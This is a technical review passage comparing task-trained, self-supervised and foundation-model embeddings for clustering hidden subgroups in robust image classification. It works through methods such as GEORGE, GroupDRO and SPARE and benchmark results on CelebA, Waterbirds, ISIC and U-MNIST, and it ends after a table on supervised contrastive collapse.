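# Which representation to cluster when inferring hidden groups: task-trained, self-supervised or foundation-model embeddings

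## Hidden groups and how clustering is used to find them

A hidden group is a subset of a dataset that no label identifies, and a classifier can fail on it while its average accuracy stays high. The usual example comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the classifier has to decide whether a person is blond. Only 6% of the blond faces belong to men. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, a 2020 study, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) trained a standard network on this task and measured 95.7% accuracy over all faces but 40.3% on blond men. A network newly trained for *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) still reached only 43.4% on its worst group. Blond men appear in just 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, and at that share, getting 60% of them wrong lowers overall accuracy by about half a percentage point.

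One remedy for missing group labels is to guess the groups by clustering. A network turns each training image into a vector, called an embedding, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into clusters, which are used as the group labels. The clusters depend on which network produced theembeddings, and researchers disagree about which one to use.

The vocabulary comes largely from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. A group is the set of examples that share a class label and a value of some other attribute, so two hair colours and two genders make four groups. The attribute is spurious if it predicts the label in the training data without determining it, as gender does for hair colour. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier does worst on. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation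 (ERM), picks the parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, and $\ell$ a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. Blond men supply fewer than 1% of the terms in this sum. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the overall average with the average loss of the worst-off group:

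$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the group of example i and $n_g$ the number of examples in group g. The algorithm keeps a weight for every group, raises the weight when the group's loss is high, and scales each training update by the weight of the group that the example came from.

GroupDRO minimizes the highest group loss, so it has little effect when a large network fits every training image and every group's loss is close to zero. With default settings, Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA from both ERM and GroupDRO. A much stronger penalty on the size of the network's weights raised GroupDRO to 86.7%, and a wider search over settings raised it to 88.9%. A poor result from a clustering pipeline that uses GroupDRO may therefore come from the training settings rather than from bad clusters.

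The larger obstacle is that GroupDRO needs a group label on every training example. These labels can take expert time to produce, and *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) points out that the groups may be unknown to begin with. Methods that don't need group labels have become strong. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) reports 91.80% worst-group accuracy on CelebA without group annotations. It builds on a frozen vision transformer, so this result is not directly comparable with older ones from ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network.

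### From embeddings to group labels

GEORGE, a 2020 method from Sohoni and colleagues, set the pattern for later work. It first passes every training image through a network and keeps the activations of the next-to-last layer, which for a ResNet-50 are 2,048 numbers per image.

Many pipelines then reduce the number of dimensions. Sohoni and colleagues used UMAP, an algorithm that maps the vectors into two dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring points close together. On some datasets they instead kept a single number, the component of the embedding perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary, which roughly orders the images by how wrong the classifier is about them. They skipped the reduction for embeddings from a large pretrained model, because the raw vectors generally clustered better. The best preprocessing therefore varies with the embedding, and a published comparison of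 two embeddings sometimes also compares two preprocessing methods.

The next step is to cluster the images of each class separately, usually with k-means or a mixture of Gaussians. To choose the number of clusters, Sohoni and colleagues tried every number from two to ten and kept the one with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the next one. They also noticed that standard algorithms often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these are frequently the rare groups that clustering is meant to find. They therefore split each cluster into five and kept the pieces that were large enough and scored better on their own.

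The last step is to train a new network, commonly with GroupDRO, using the cluster numbers in place of group labels. Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, also cluster within each class, but instead of using GroupDRO they weight each cluster by its average loss divided by its size, so that small clusters with high loss count most. Clusters in the validation set can also be used to choose which saved version of the network to keep, based on each version's lowest accuracy on any cluster.

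Clusters rarely match the true groups well, but robust training can tolerate a fair amount of error. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA by giving GroupDRO 64 groups defined using lipstick in place of gender, plus four distractor attributes such as eyeglasses and smiling. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

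Clustering within each class, rather than over the whole training set, avoids two problems. The first is that clusters may only reproduce the class labels, which are already known. In a network trained to separate the classes, that split is likely to be the most prominent one. The second is that a cluster that mixes classes can hide the group of interest. In the Waterbirds benchmark, where the background is the spurious attribute, the training set has 56 waterbirds on land and, going by the dataset's proportions, roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. A single cluster of all the birds on land would correctly separate the backgrounds, but its average loss would be low because nearly all of its members are landbirds that are easy to classify, so GroupDRO would not upweight it. Splitting only the waterbird class by background isolates the 56 waterbirds on land.

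Even within a class, a clustering algorithm groups examples by whatever variation dominates the distances between their vectors. Blond faces differ in gender, but also in pose, lighting, age and backdrop. If gender accounts for little of the distance in an embedding, the clusters will reflect something else, and robust training on those clusters cannot recover blond men as a group.

### Three families of embedding

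Task-trained features come from a network trained on the task's labels by ERM. Seo and colleagues trained such a network to classify hair colour and plotted its embeddings. They found that blond women lay close together, as did men who were not blond, although the network was never given gender labels.

A self-supervised encoder learns from images without labels or captions. Typically, it learns to produce matching outputs for two different crops of the same image. Because this training does not involve the task, it does not push the encoder to discard information that is unnecessary for predicting the task's labels.

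Foundation-model embeddings come from a large network trained on broad data and then applied without training on the task. Two that recur in this literature are BiT, which learned from a very large collection of labelled images, and CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argue in *DINOv2* that training on captions limits the information CLIP retains, because a caption only approximates what is in the image.

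The three families overlap. ERM models on these benchmarks are seldom trained from scratch. Sagawa and colleagues, and later Sohoni and colleagues, started with a pretrained ResNet-50, so their "task-trained" embeddings are general-purpose ones trained further on the task. DINOv2 is both a self-supervised encoder and a foundation model. Oquab and colleagues trained it without labels or captions on 142 million images, selected automatically for variety, and they present its features as usable on new tasks without further training. Its successor also belongs to both families; Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled it to seven billion parameters and call it a vision foundation model. When a study reports that "self-supervised" or "foundation" embeddings did better, the useful details are what signal the encoder learned from, how broad its data were, and whether it ever saw the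 task's labels.

### Four benchmark datasets

Most of the comparisons use some of the same four datasets.

- Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another, with 95% of waterbirds over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart, and the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images.
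- CelebA comes with 40 annotated attributes per face, of which the benchmark takes blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. The other annotations let researchers build further tasks from the same photographs, such as detecting pale skin or a double chin.
- ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions that the classifier must sort into benign and malignant, and 48% of the benign ones include a brightly coloured patch that makes them easy. About half of the patch-free images show lesions that needed a biopsy to diagnose, and these form the hardest group.
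- U-MNIST asks whether a handwritten digit is below five or not, after its makers removed 95% of the 8s from the familiar MNIST collection. The hidden groups are the ten digits, and the 8s make up 1.2% of their class.

These four datasets are still in use. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) evaluates on all of them and adds a coloured version of MNIST. But the datasets pose different problems. In Waterbirds and CelebA, an attribute correlates with the label, whereas in U-MNIST the 8s are simply rare.

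ISIC is harder to interpret because even the true group labels barely improve the final score. On patch-free lesions, GroupDRO with those labels had an area under the ROC curve of 0.923 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.922 for ERM. Better clusters can therefore hardly raise the score, so ISIC is informative mainly about the clusters themselves.

The Waterbirds training set is skewed, but its validation set shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds. A practitioner without group labels would not normally have such a balanced validation set. Sohoni and colleagues' method reached 83.3% worst-group accuracy with the original validation set, but 76.2% when they reweighted the validation images to match the training proportions. This seven-point difference is a reason to be careful when comparing Waterbirds results from different papers.

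### Measuring the clusters

All four datasets have group labels, which researchers leave out of the clustering and use afterwards to score the clusters. Cluster precision is the share of a cluster that belongs to a given group. Cluster recall is the share of the group that falls in the cluster.

Suppose a class contains 1,000 blond faces, 60 of them men, and one cluster contains 200 of those faces, 50 of them men. The cluster's precision for blond men is 50/200, or 25%, and its recall is 50/60, or 83%. Three quarters of the cluster are women, but men are still about four times as common in it as in the class.

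Precision-at-10 is the share of a cluster's top ten members that come from the true group, where the method ranks members by how strongly they belong to the cluster. If eight of the first ten faces in the example are men, precision-at-10 is 0.8, although precision over the whole cluster is 25%. *GH-ESD* (2025), which finds errors in tasks such as object detection, uses this measure, arguing that recall changes with the rule for matching discovered clusters to true groups. However, precision-at-10 doesn't measure how much of the true group a cluster covers, so a cluster of just ten faces, all of them men, would score 1.0 with a recall of 17%.

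### Training a new model and auditing an old one

The pipeline above produces a new, more robust model, but the same clusters can also be used to audit an existing one. A separate literature studies this use as slice discovery. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a slice discovery method as one that takes a trained classifier and a labelled dataset and returns a set of functions that assign examples to slices. The method succeeds if, for every true slice on which the classifier underperforms, some discovered slice matches it with precision above a chosen threshold. In recent medical work, *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) looks for attributes, such as the view from which an X-ray was taken, that are associated with a much higher error rate among images of the same class.

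Clusters can also give an auditor a rough estimate of worst-group accuracy. For the ERM model on CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues found 56.7% accuracy on the worst cluster, compared with a true worst-group accuracy of 40.3%. Although the estimate was too high, it would have alerted an auditor to a problem that the overall accuracy of 95.7% did not reveal.

Training and auditing put different demands on an embedding. In training, a blond man who lands in the wrong cluster is still treated as part of the majority, so recall matters a good deal, while GroupDRO can tolerate impurity. An auditor looks at a handful of images and tries to name what they have in common, so ten clean examples are more useful than a large mixed cluster. Access also differs, because someone auditing a commercial model through its API may see only its predictions and then cannot cluster the model's own features.

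Some evidence suggests that the best embedding also differs between auditing and retraining. For auditing natural-image classifiers, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP and BiT embeddings beat the classifier's own activations by nearly 15 percentage points in mean precision-at-10, although CLIP's lead was much smaller where a spurious correlation had caused the errors. Sohoni and colleagues, who clustered in order to retrain, got better results from task-trained features than from BiT on three of their four datasets. The two studies also used different data and clustering algorithms, so their different purposes may not explain the different results. Still, an embedding's better performance in auditing is weak grounds for choosing it for training.

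## The case for clustering the task-trained model's own features

The case for clustering a task-trained model's features is that they must encode any spurious attribute the model relies on. For example, a classifier that mislabels blond men because it uses gender as a cue for hair colour must represent gender somewhere in its features. The more the model relies on the attribute, the further apart the attribute's values should lie in the embedding, and the more easily a clustering algorithm can separate the groups. There is no particular reason to expect a general-purpose encoder to separate gender more strongly than pose, lighting or age.

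### Why training can bring a hidden group to the surface

Suppose the examples of one class differ in two independent attributes, and all other variation is negligible. The first is the hidden attribute that defines the groups. Its two values lie 4 units apart in the embedding, and 5% of the examples have the rare value. The second is unrelated to the task, such as whether a face is turned left or right. Its two values lie 2 units apart, and each occurs in half of the examples.

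K-means with two clusters ("two-means") looks for the split that explains the most variance. If a split puts a share p of the examples in one cluster and the two cluster means are Δ apart, the overall mean lies (1 − p)Δ from the mean of that cluster and pΔ from the mean of the other. The split therefore explains

$$p(1-p)^2\Delta^2 + (1-p)p^2\Delta^2 = p(1-p)\Delta^2$$

The hidden attribute contributes 0.05 × 0.95 × 4² = 0.76 to the variance, and the direction of the face contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 2² = 1.00. Two-means therefore sorts the faces by direction, even though the hidden attribute moves a face's representation twice as far.

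Training on the task can reverse this. The hidden attribute predicts the label in the dataset as a whole, so amplifying it lowers the training loss. The direction of the face doesn't help predict the label, so it can fade from the features. If the first distance grows to 6 and the second shrinks to 1, the two values become 1.71 and 0.25, and two-means isolates the 5%.

The formula also shows how much amplification a rare group needs. If the group makes up 5% of examples, the hidden attribute must separate examples by 2.3 times the distance that a balanced attribute does before two-means splits on it. At 1%, it must separate them by five times that distance. Using more clusters reduces the separation required. With four clusters and no noise, k-means would recover all four combinations in the example even before training. But real embeddings contain many such attributes, and each additional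 binary attribute doubles the number of combinations.

Whether training really stretches the spurious attribute is partly a mathematical question, which Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, answer for a simplified case. Each of their inputs is the sum of a core feature $v_c$ that defines the class, a spurious feature $v_s$, and noise. They train a two-layer network by gradient descent from random weights and calculate how much each feature contributes to the output during the first steps. Leaving out the error terms, the contributions for the class coded +1 are

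$$f(v_c)\approx \frac{2\eta\zeta^2 t}{d}\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n},\qquad f(v_s)\approx \frac{2\eta\zeta^2 t}{d}\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here t is the number of steps, η the step size, d the input dimension and ζ a constant that depends on the activation function. Of the n examples, $n_c$ belong to the class, and $n_{c,s}$ of those carry the spurious feature. In the other class, $n_{c',s}$ examples carry it. The core feature's contribution grows with the size of the class, while the spurious feature's contribution grows with how unevenly the two classes share it.

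Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples in two equal classes, 95% of each class carries its typical spurious feature, and the spurious features are twice as large as the core ones. Up to the common factor, the core feature contributes 0.5 to an example's score and the spurious one contributes 4 × 0.45 = 1.8. A typical member of the class scores 2.3, while a member that carries the other class's spurious feature scores 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3, which is on the wrong side of zero. The gap between the groups is therefore 3.6. If only 60% of each class carried its typical feature, the gap would be 0.8, and with an even split it would be zero.

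This result is good support for the mechanism, but its setting is quite different from practice. It describes the network's output rather than its 2,048 next-to-last-layer activations, and only at the start of training. The networks in the CelebA and Waterbirds experiments also start from pretrained weights, not random ones.

### What an accuracy gap guarantees

Sohoni and colleagues give a more general argument for GEORGE that does not depend on how the network was trained. If two groups within a class had the same distribution in the embedding, any classifier using that embedding would be equally accurate on both. So if accuracy differs, the distributions differ, and the classifier's decision boundary already partly separates the groups.

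This is why GEORGE sometimes clusters only the "loss component", a single number that gives an embedding's position along the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. If the network's last layer computes a score w·h + b from the embedding h, that direction is w.

An example from the same paper shows why a failing classifier is useful here. In a two-dimensional feature space, the common group of one class is centred on (4, 4) and its rare group on (−4, 2), with the other class mirrored through the origin. As the rare groups shrink, the ERM classifier approaches adding the two coordinates, which gives the common group a score of 8 and the rare group −2. The classifier with the best worst-group performance weights the coordinates by −1 and 4, giving both groups a score of 12. The groups are therefore far apart along the failing classifier's loss component but coincide along the robust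 classifier's.

Sohoni and colleagues illustrate how much separation a gap in accuracy implies, using two groups of equal size with accuracies of 90% and 60%. If the misclassified examples form one guessed group and the correctly classified examples form the other, 80% of the first comes from the group with 60% accuracy, and 60% of the second comes from the group with 90% accuracy.

The equal group sizes matter a great deal. In a class of 1,000 examples where the less accurate group has only 50 members, the same accuracies produce 20 errors in that group and 95 in the majority. The rare group then makes up 17% of the misclassified examples, which is three and a half times its share of the class. But most of the errors still come from the majority, and they include only 40% of the rare group, so they don't recover it.

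There are other gaps in the guarantee:

- It concerns the decision boundary, and a clustering algorithm does not know where that is. The scores of a class may form one smooth hump with the rare group in its tail, in which case k-means has no natural place to cut.
- It requires a gap on the training images, because those are what the pipeline clusters. In the experiments of Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, the baseline network had a training accuracy of about 99%, which leaves very few errors to work with. The groups' scores may still differ in such a network, but the argument no longer proves that they do.
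- It does not run in reverse, since groups can be equally accurate and still lie apart. In the skin-lesion dataset ISIC, where benign images far outnumber malignant ones, ERM classified every benign image correctly, with or without a coloured patch. The two kinds of benign image nevertheless fell into different clusters more than 99% of the time.

Sohoni and colleagues also prove that, as the training set grows, GEORGE can approach the best possible worst-group loss as fast as GroupDRO does with the true group labels. The proof assumes that the clustering algorithm has access to a feature space in which each group forms its own Gaussian cloud. How closely a network's features match this assumption depends partly on its architecture. On U-MNIST, the digit task with few 8s, a small convolutional network separated the digits within each class well, and much more clearly than a fully connected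 network did.

### What GEORGE found

Sohoni and colleagues used the silhouette score to make most of the choices in GEORGE's first step. Gaussian mixtures scored better than k-means, and the best-scoring representation varied by dataset. They clustered a two-dimensional UMAP projection on U-MNIST and ISIC, and the loss component alone on Waterbirds and CelebA. They did not split the loss-component clusters further, because splitting a single dimension tended to produce odd intervals.

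On the two benchmarks built around a spurious correlation, the default method keeps only one dimension of the embedding. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this roughly amounts to picking out the examples the network got wrong or nearly wrong. Results on these benchmarks are therefore evidence that errors help to find groups, but much weaker evidence about the geometry of the full embedding.

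The table below shows how well the best-matching cluster captured each badly served group. The cluster reached at least the listed precision and recall in the given share of runs. The last column is the precision divided by the group's share of its class.

| Group | Share of class | Precision | Recall | Runs | Precision ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST, digit 8 | 1.2% | 54% | 74% | 80% | 45 |
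| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% | 100% | 3.8 |
| Waterbirds, landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% | 100% | 6.6 |
| ISIC, no patch | about half | 99% | 59% | 100% | about 2 |
| ISIC, biopsy needed | 23% | 77% | 92% | 70% | 3.3 |
| CelebA, blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% | 100% | 2.3 |

ISIC fits the thesis best. Only benign lesions have a patch in this dataset, so training rewards a network for encoding it. The patch also divides the benign class almost evenly, which makes clustering easiest. The recall of 59% understates the result, because GEORGE often split the patch-free images into several clusters. When these clusters were merged, they had precision above 99% and recall above 97%. The split was also meaningful, since in 70% of runs one patch-free cluster consisted mostly of lesions that had needed a biopsy, which the training labels did not record.

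Clustering works on U-MNIST for a different reason. A network can hardly tell digits below five from the rest without recognising shapes, so its features separate the individual digits as a by-product, even though no shortcut is involved. In 60% of runs, GEORGE also divided the 7s by handwriting style. It often found a small cluster of 7s with a bar through the stem, on which the classifier's accuracy was below 90%.

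On Waterbirds, the clusters catch nearly all of the birds from the rare groups, along with many from the common ones. These clusters were enough for GEORGE to raise worst-group accuracy to 76.2%, from 63.3% with ERM. Clustering works less well on CelebA, where the best cluster contains 88% of the blond men but six of every seven members are women. GEORGE reached 53.7% worst-group accuracy there, compared with 40.3% for ERM and 89.3% for GroupDRO with the true groups.

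Even the gain over ERM on CelebA may have little to do with the clusters. As controls, Sohoni and colleagues ran GroupDRO with random groups of the same sizes as the true ones, and with the two classes as the only groups, and both did better than GEORGE on this dataset. All the GroupDRO runs used a weight penalty a thousand times stronger than ERM's and counteracted the imbalance between blond and non-blond faces. These two differences could account for much of the improvement. CelebA is also the only dataset where replacing the task-trained features with BiT embeddings helped.

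### Clustering the full embedding on CelebA

Task-trained features did better in other work on the same photographs. Seo and colleagues trained their base network for 100 epochs, then clustered its embeddings within each class instead of clustering a single loss component. Using the clusters as "pseudo-attributes" in place of gender labels raised worst-group accuracy on hair colour from 41.0% to 82.5%. GroupDRO with the gender labels reached 87.9%.

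They repeated the hair-colour experiment for 21 other CelebA attributes, again with gender as the spurious attribute. Averaged over all 22 tasks, worst-group accuracy was 39.9% for the base network, 69.8% for the clustering method and 69.7% for GroupDRO with gender labels. The clustering method improved on the base network in every task, which is much broader evidence than the hair-colour experiment alone.

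This evidence about the clusters is still indirect. The method beat GroupDRO on some tasks, such as detecting necklaces (41.9% against 24.3%) and heavy makeup (39.8% against 21.4%). Better recovery of gender cannot explain these gains, since GroupDRO had the gender labels. Either the clusters captured other attributes that mattered, or the weighting rule, which gives more weight to small clusters with high loss, contributed to the gains. GroupDRO did better on arched eyebrows, with 69.4% against 54.4% for the clusters.

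The same caution applies to the difference between 82.5% here and GEORGE's 53.7%. Both pipelines clustered features from a network trained to classify hair colour on CelebA, but they differed in how they trained the network, how much of the embedding they kept, and how they used the clusters. The loss component is a plausible cause of the gap, because it merges blond men with all other blond faces that have a high loss, but neither study isolates its effect.

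To examine the clusters directly, Le and colleagues ran k-means on the CelebA features of an ERM network, this time over the whole training set instead of class by class. They then labeled each cluster with its most common class, or its most common gender, and measured its purity, which is the share of its images that match the label.

| Number of clusters | Purity by gender | Purity by hair colour |
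|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.5% | 95.6% |
| 8 | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| 16 | 97.8% | 97.0% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the clusters follow the spurious attribute even more closely than the class. The numbers are less impressive when compared with what clusters would score without any information about gender within a class. The paper's table of training counts lists 53,483 non-blond men, 1,558 non-blond women, 18,417 blond women and 1,102 blond men. Clusters that matched hair colour perfectly, and nothing more, would have a gender purity of (53,483 + 18,417) / 74,560, or 96.4%. The result for four clusters is hardly any higher, at 96.5%.

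(The paper's text gives different proportions, which would put this base rate at 85% and make the purities more informative. But those proportions match the test set with the labels of two groups swapped, so the training counts are the better guide.)

With 16 clusters, gender purity is 1.4 percentage points above the base rate, so the clusters contain some information about gender beyond hair colour. But they may still contain no information about the group of interest, blond men. If all 1,102 blond men were in clusters dominated by blond women, and the other three groups separated perfectly, gender purity would be 98.5%, higher than any value Le and colleagues measured. To know whether the clustering found the blond men, one would need the precision and recall for them within the blond class.

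A later experiment in the same paper is more informative. The paper's method, PruSC, removes about half of a trained network's weights. It chooses which weights to keep using a loss that draws together images of the same class from different clusters and pushes apart images from the same cluster. On CelebA, PruSC reached 89.6% worst-group accuracy with k-means clusters from the ERM features, compared with 84.8% with true gender labels. Accuracy fell to 64.9% when Le and colleagues instead grouped images by whether an early version of the network had classified them correctly.

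The full embedding therefore seems to contain useful information that the pattern of errors does not. Changing the groups also changed the balanced subset of images used for pruning and fine-tuning, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap of almost 25 points.

### Making the spurious attribute stand out

If the features are useful because the model relies on a shortcut, increasing that reliance before clustering could help. Sohoni and colleagues did this with regularisation. They raised the penalty on the weights from 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and to 0.1 for CelebA, and lowered the learning rate for both. They report that stronger regularisation pushes examples further apart along the loss component. It also stops the network from memorising the exceptions to the shortcut, so an accuracy gap remains on the training set. They trained a regularised and an ordinary network, used the silhouette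 score to choose between them, and selected the regularised one on both datasets. The slice discovery method FACTS also deliberately amplifies the spurious correlation before it looks for groups.

Another option is to cluster early in training. Yang and colleagues calculate that the spurious feature can dominate the output in the first steps, before the network has learned the exceptions. When they trained a small convolutional network on coloured digits, colour almost entirely determined its output until the second epoch. Their method, SPARE, clusters the outputs within the first few epochs, then samples each cluster in inverse proportion to its size for the rest of training. This avoids training a second network from scratch.

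SPARE's results are strong. Le and colleagues list its published worst-group accuracies as 90.3% on CelebA, the best of the ten methods they compared, and 91.6% on Waterbirds. It is less clear how much supervision these results needed. Yang and colleagues say SPARE can work without group labels in the validation set, while Le and colleagues count it among the methods that use such labels to choose settings, including the epoch at which to cluster. This could matter a lot on Waterbirds, which has a balanced validation set.

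The clearest comparison of early and late clustering comes from Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*. They call their first network "bias-capturing", but they train it in the ordinary way and rely on its tendency to learn the easier pattern. Their main experiment uses handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with each digit usually appearing on its own colour. They take the network's embeddings after 10 or 80 epochs, cluster them with k-means, and train a new network with a penalty that makes its embeddings of images in the same cluster less alike. The table gives accuracy on test images with random background colours.

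| Training images with the usual colour | ERM | Clusters after 80 epochs | Clusters after 10 epochs | True colour labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 53.9% | 55.3% | 52.3% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 82.2% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 74.4% | 92.9% | 93.9% |
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 88.1% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

When colour predicts the digit almost perfectly, the timing of the clustering hardly matters, and the clusters are as good as the true labels. The early clusters help at every level of correlation, but at 99.5% the late clusters lose nearly all of their value. By late in training, the network has learned to recognise many of the digits, and its features reflect shape as well as colour. At 99.0% the late clusters do one point worse than ERM, though the ERM figures come from an earlier paper and a difference that small may not mean much.

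These clusters had an advantage that a practitioner would rarely have, because Barbano and colleagues fitted k-means to a validation set in which every colour was equally common for every digit. They then assigned the training images to the resulting clusters. In the variance formula, each unusual colour's share of its class was therefore 10% when k-means ran, instead of a small fraction of 1%.

The benefit of clustering early in training also did not carry over to faces. On CelebA, Barbano and colleagues compared embeddings after 30 and 50 epochs. For hair colour, accuracy on a balanced test set was 84.4% with the 30-epoch embeddings and 84.0% with the 50-epoch ones, a difference well within the spread between runs. For heavy makeup, the earlier embeddings did worse, at 67.6% against 72.2%. However, 30 epochs out of 50 is not very early, and this network started from pretrained weights,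 so its features may never have gone through a phase in which they encoded only gender.

Heatmaps can help an auditor check what the images in a cluster have in common. *UDIS* (Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) clusters test images by repeatedly merging the closest pairs of next-to-last-layer embeddings. It then shows an auditor the clusters whose accuracy is less than two thirds of the overall accuracy, along with a Grad-CAM heatmap for each image that marks the regions that most influenced the prediction. The clustering does not use the heatmaps.

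To test this, Krishnakumar and colleagues trained a network to detect smiles on a version of CelebA in which smiling was correlated with black hair. The network was 93% accurate, but in the clusters where it did worst, the heatmaps centred on the hair instead of the mouth. One of these clusters contained people in hats, which would make sense if the network treated hidden hair as hair that is not black. They also observed that each split down the tree tended to produce one cluster with higher accuracy and one with lower, as expected if the direction of error were among the main sources of variation in the embedding. However, this evidence consists of example images, and a planted bias is easier to recognise for an auditor who already knows about it.

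### Weak reliance and competing shortcuts

The features can only reveal attributes that affect them. In the equation for the spurious feature's contribution, the term $n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}$ is zero when both classes share the attribute equally, so the groups receive the same output however visible the attribute is in the image. The digit experiment shows the same effect in a trained network, where reducing the share of usual colours from 99.7% to 99.5% made good late clusters nearly useless.

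This need not matter to someone who wants a more robust version of the same model. If the model barely uses an attribute, that attribute will rarely cause a large accuracy gap. Le and colleagues evaluated PruSC on several CelebA attributes at once, and the improvements closely tracked how much the model relied on each attribute. When they defined the groups by hair colour and beards, worst-group accuracy rose from 42.3% with ERM to 89.6% with PruSC. For heavy makeup, it rose from 79.0% to 88.7%. For age, it fell from 88.2% to 82.0%.

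The last result also points to a risk, because a method that treats clusters as shortcuts will act on whatever the clusters contain, including harmless attributes. Barbano and colleagues tested uninformative labels by assigning the colour labels at random in the 99.5% setting, and accuracy dropped from 72.1% to 66.7%. When they used the digit itself as the colour label, accuracy stayed at the ERM level, but only because they had a balanced validation set, which led their search over settings to switch off the harmful penalty.

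A network may also rely on several spurious attributes at once. Suppose one separates a 5% minority by 6 units and another separates a different 5% by 4. They explain 1.71 and 0.76 units of variance, so two-means splits the data by the first attribute and spreads the second minority over both clusters in proportion to their sizes. Robust training on those clusters would not help the second minority, and might make the network rely more on the second attribute.

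Using more clusters helps up to a point. Le and colleagues found that PruSC's results on CelebA were low and unstable with fewer than eight clusters and fairly steady with eight or more. In a plot of their ERM features, the non-blond faces formed separate regions for young people and for people with beards, so several attributes were visible at once. But too many clusters split real groups. On U-MNIST, Sohoni and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy of 95.0% with two clusters per class, 96.3% with five and 90.8% with a hundred, which is below ERM's 93.9%.

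Mislabelled images also end up on the wrong side of the boundary, even when no shortcut is involved, which makes hidden groups even harder to identify. When Sohoni and colleagues added false labels to U-MNIST and ISIC, GEORGE kept working only while each class had fewer false labels than its smallest group had members. They did not test this on Waterbirds, where the smallest group is about 1% of the data, so a label error rate common in real datasets could hide that group.

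After very long training, a network that fits every training image may give all examples of a class nearly the same embedding (class collapse), which leaves little variation within the class to cluster. Task-trained features are therefore most useful when the network has learned the shortcut but not yet memorised the exceptions, a point that is hard to identify without group labels.

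## The case for self-supervised encoders

Separating one blond face from another doesn't lower a hair-colour classifier's training loss, and some losses are lowest when every blond face has the same embedding, an effect called class collapse. Self-supervised training doesn't reward this collapse, because gender can be as useful as hair colour for matching two views of one photograph and separating them from other photographs.

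### What supervised contrastive training erases

Collapse is easiest to derive for supervised contrastive learning (SupCon), which trains an encoder f by comparing images in pairs. For an image $x_i$, let $P_i$ be the other images in the training batch with the same label and $N_i$ those with a different label. The loss is

$$L_{\text{sup}}(x_i)=-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{x^+\in P_i}\log\frac{e^{f(x_i)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x_i)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}+\sum_{x^-\in N_i}e^{f(x_i)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}}$$

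The embeddings have length one, so their dot products measure similarity, and the constant τ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. Each fraction approaches one as $x_i$ moves towards images of its own class and away from the rest. With two classes, the loss is lowest when all the embeddings of one class are at a single point and all those of the other are at the opposite point. Clustering then can't find groups within either class, because the embeddings in each class are identical.

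Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, study how collapse affects a class with two hidden subclasses. They freeze a collapsed encoder, average the embeddings of some labelled examples from each subclass, and classify new images by their similarity to the two averages. An image counts as an error unless the classifier rates the correct subclass at least γ times as likely as the wrong one, for some γ above 1. If the collapse is exact, the two averages coincide, so both subclasses get a probability of one half and every image counts as an error. They prove that the error rate on new images approaches 100% as the sample sizes grow.

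The margin γ makes the result sound worse than it is. Under ordinary scoring, the same classifier would get about half of the images right, but that is no better than guessing, so the embedding is still useless for finding groups.

Chen and colleagues tested this on real images by training encoders on coarse labels, freezing them, and training a linear classifier to predict finer labels. One encoder used InfoNCE, a purely self-supervised loss that pulls together two views of an image and pushes other images away. The last column shows their own method, Thanos.

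| Dataset | Coarse classes | Fine classes | SupCon | InfoNCE | Thanos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 51.8% | 77.6% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 100 | 56.1% | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100, uneven fine classes | 20 | 100 | 49.8% | 56.4% | 59.7% |
| MNIST | 2 | 10 | 95.4% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67 | 200 | 43.9% | 44.9% | 49.6% |

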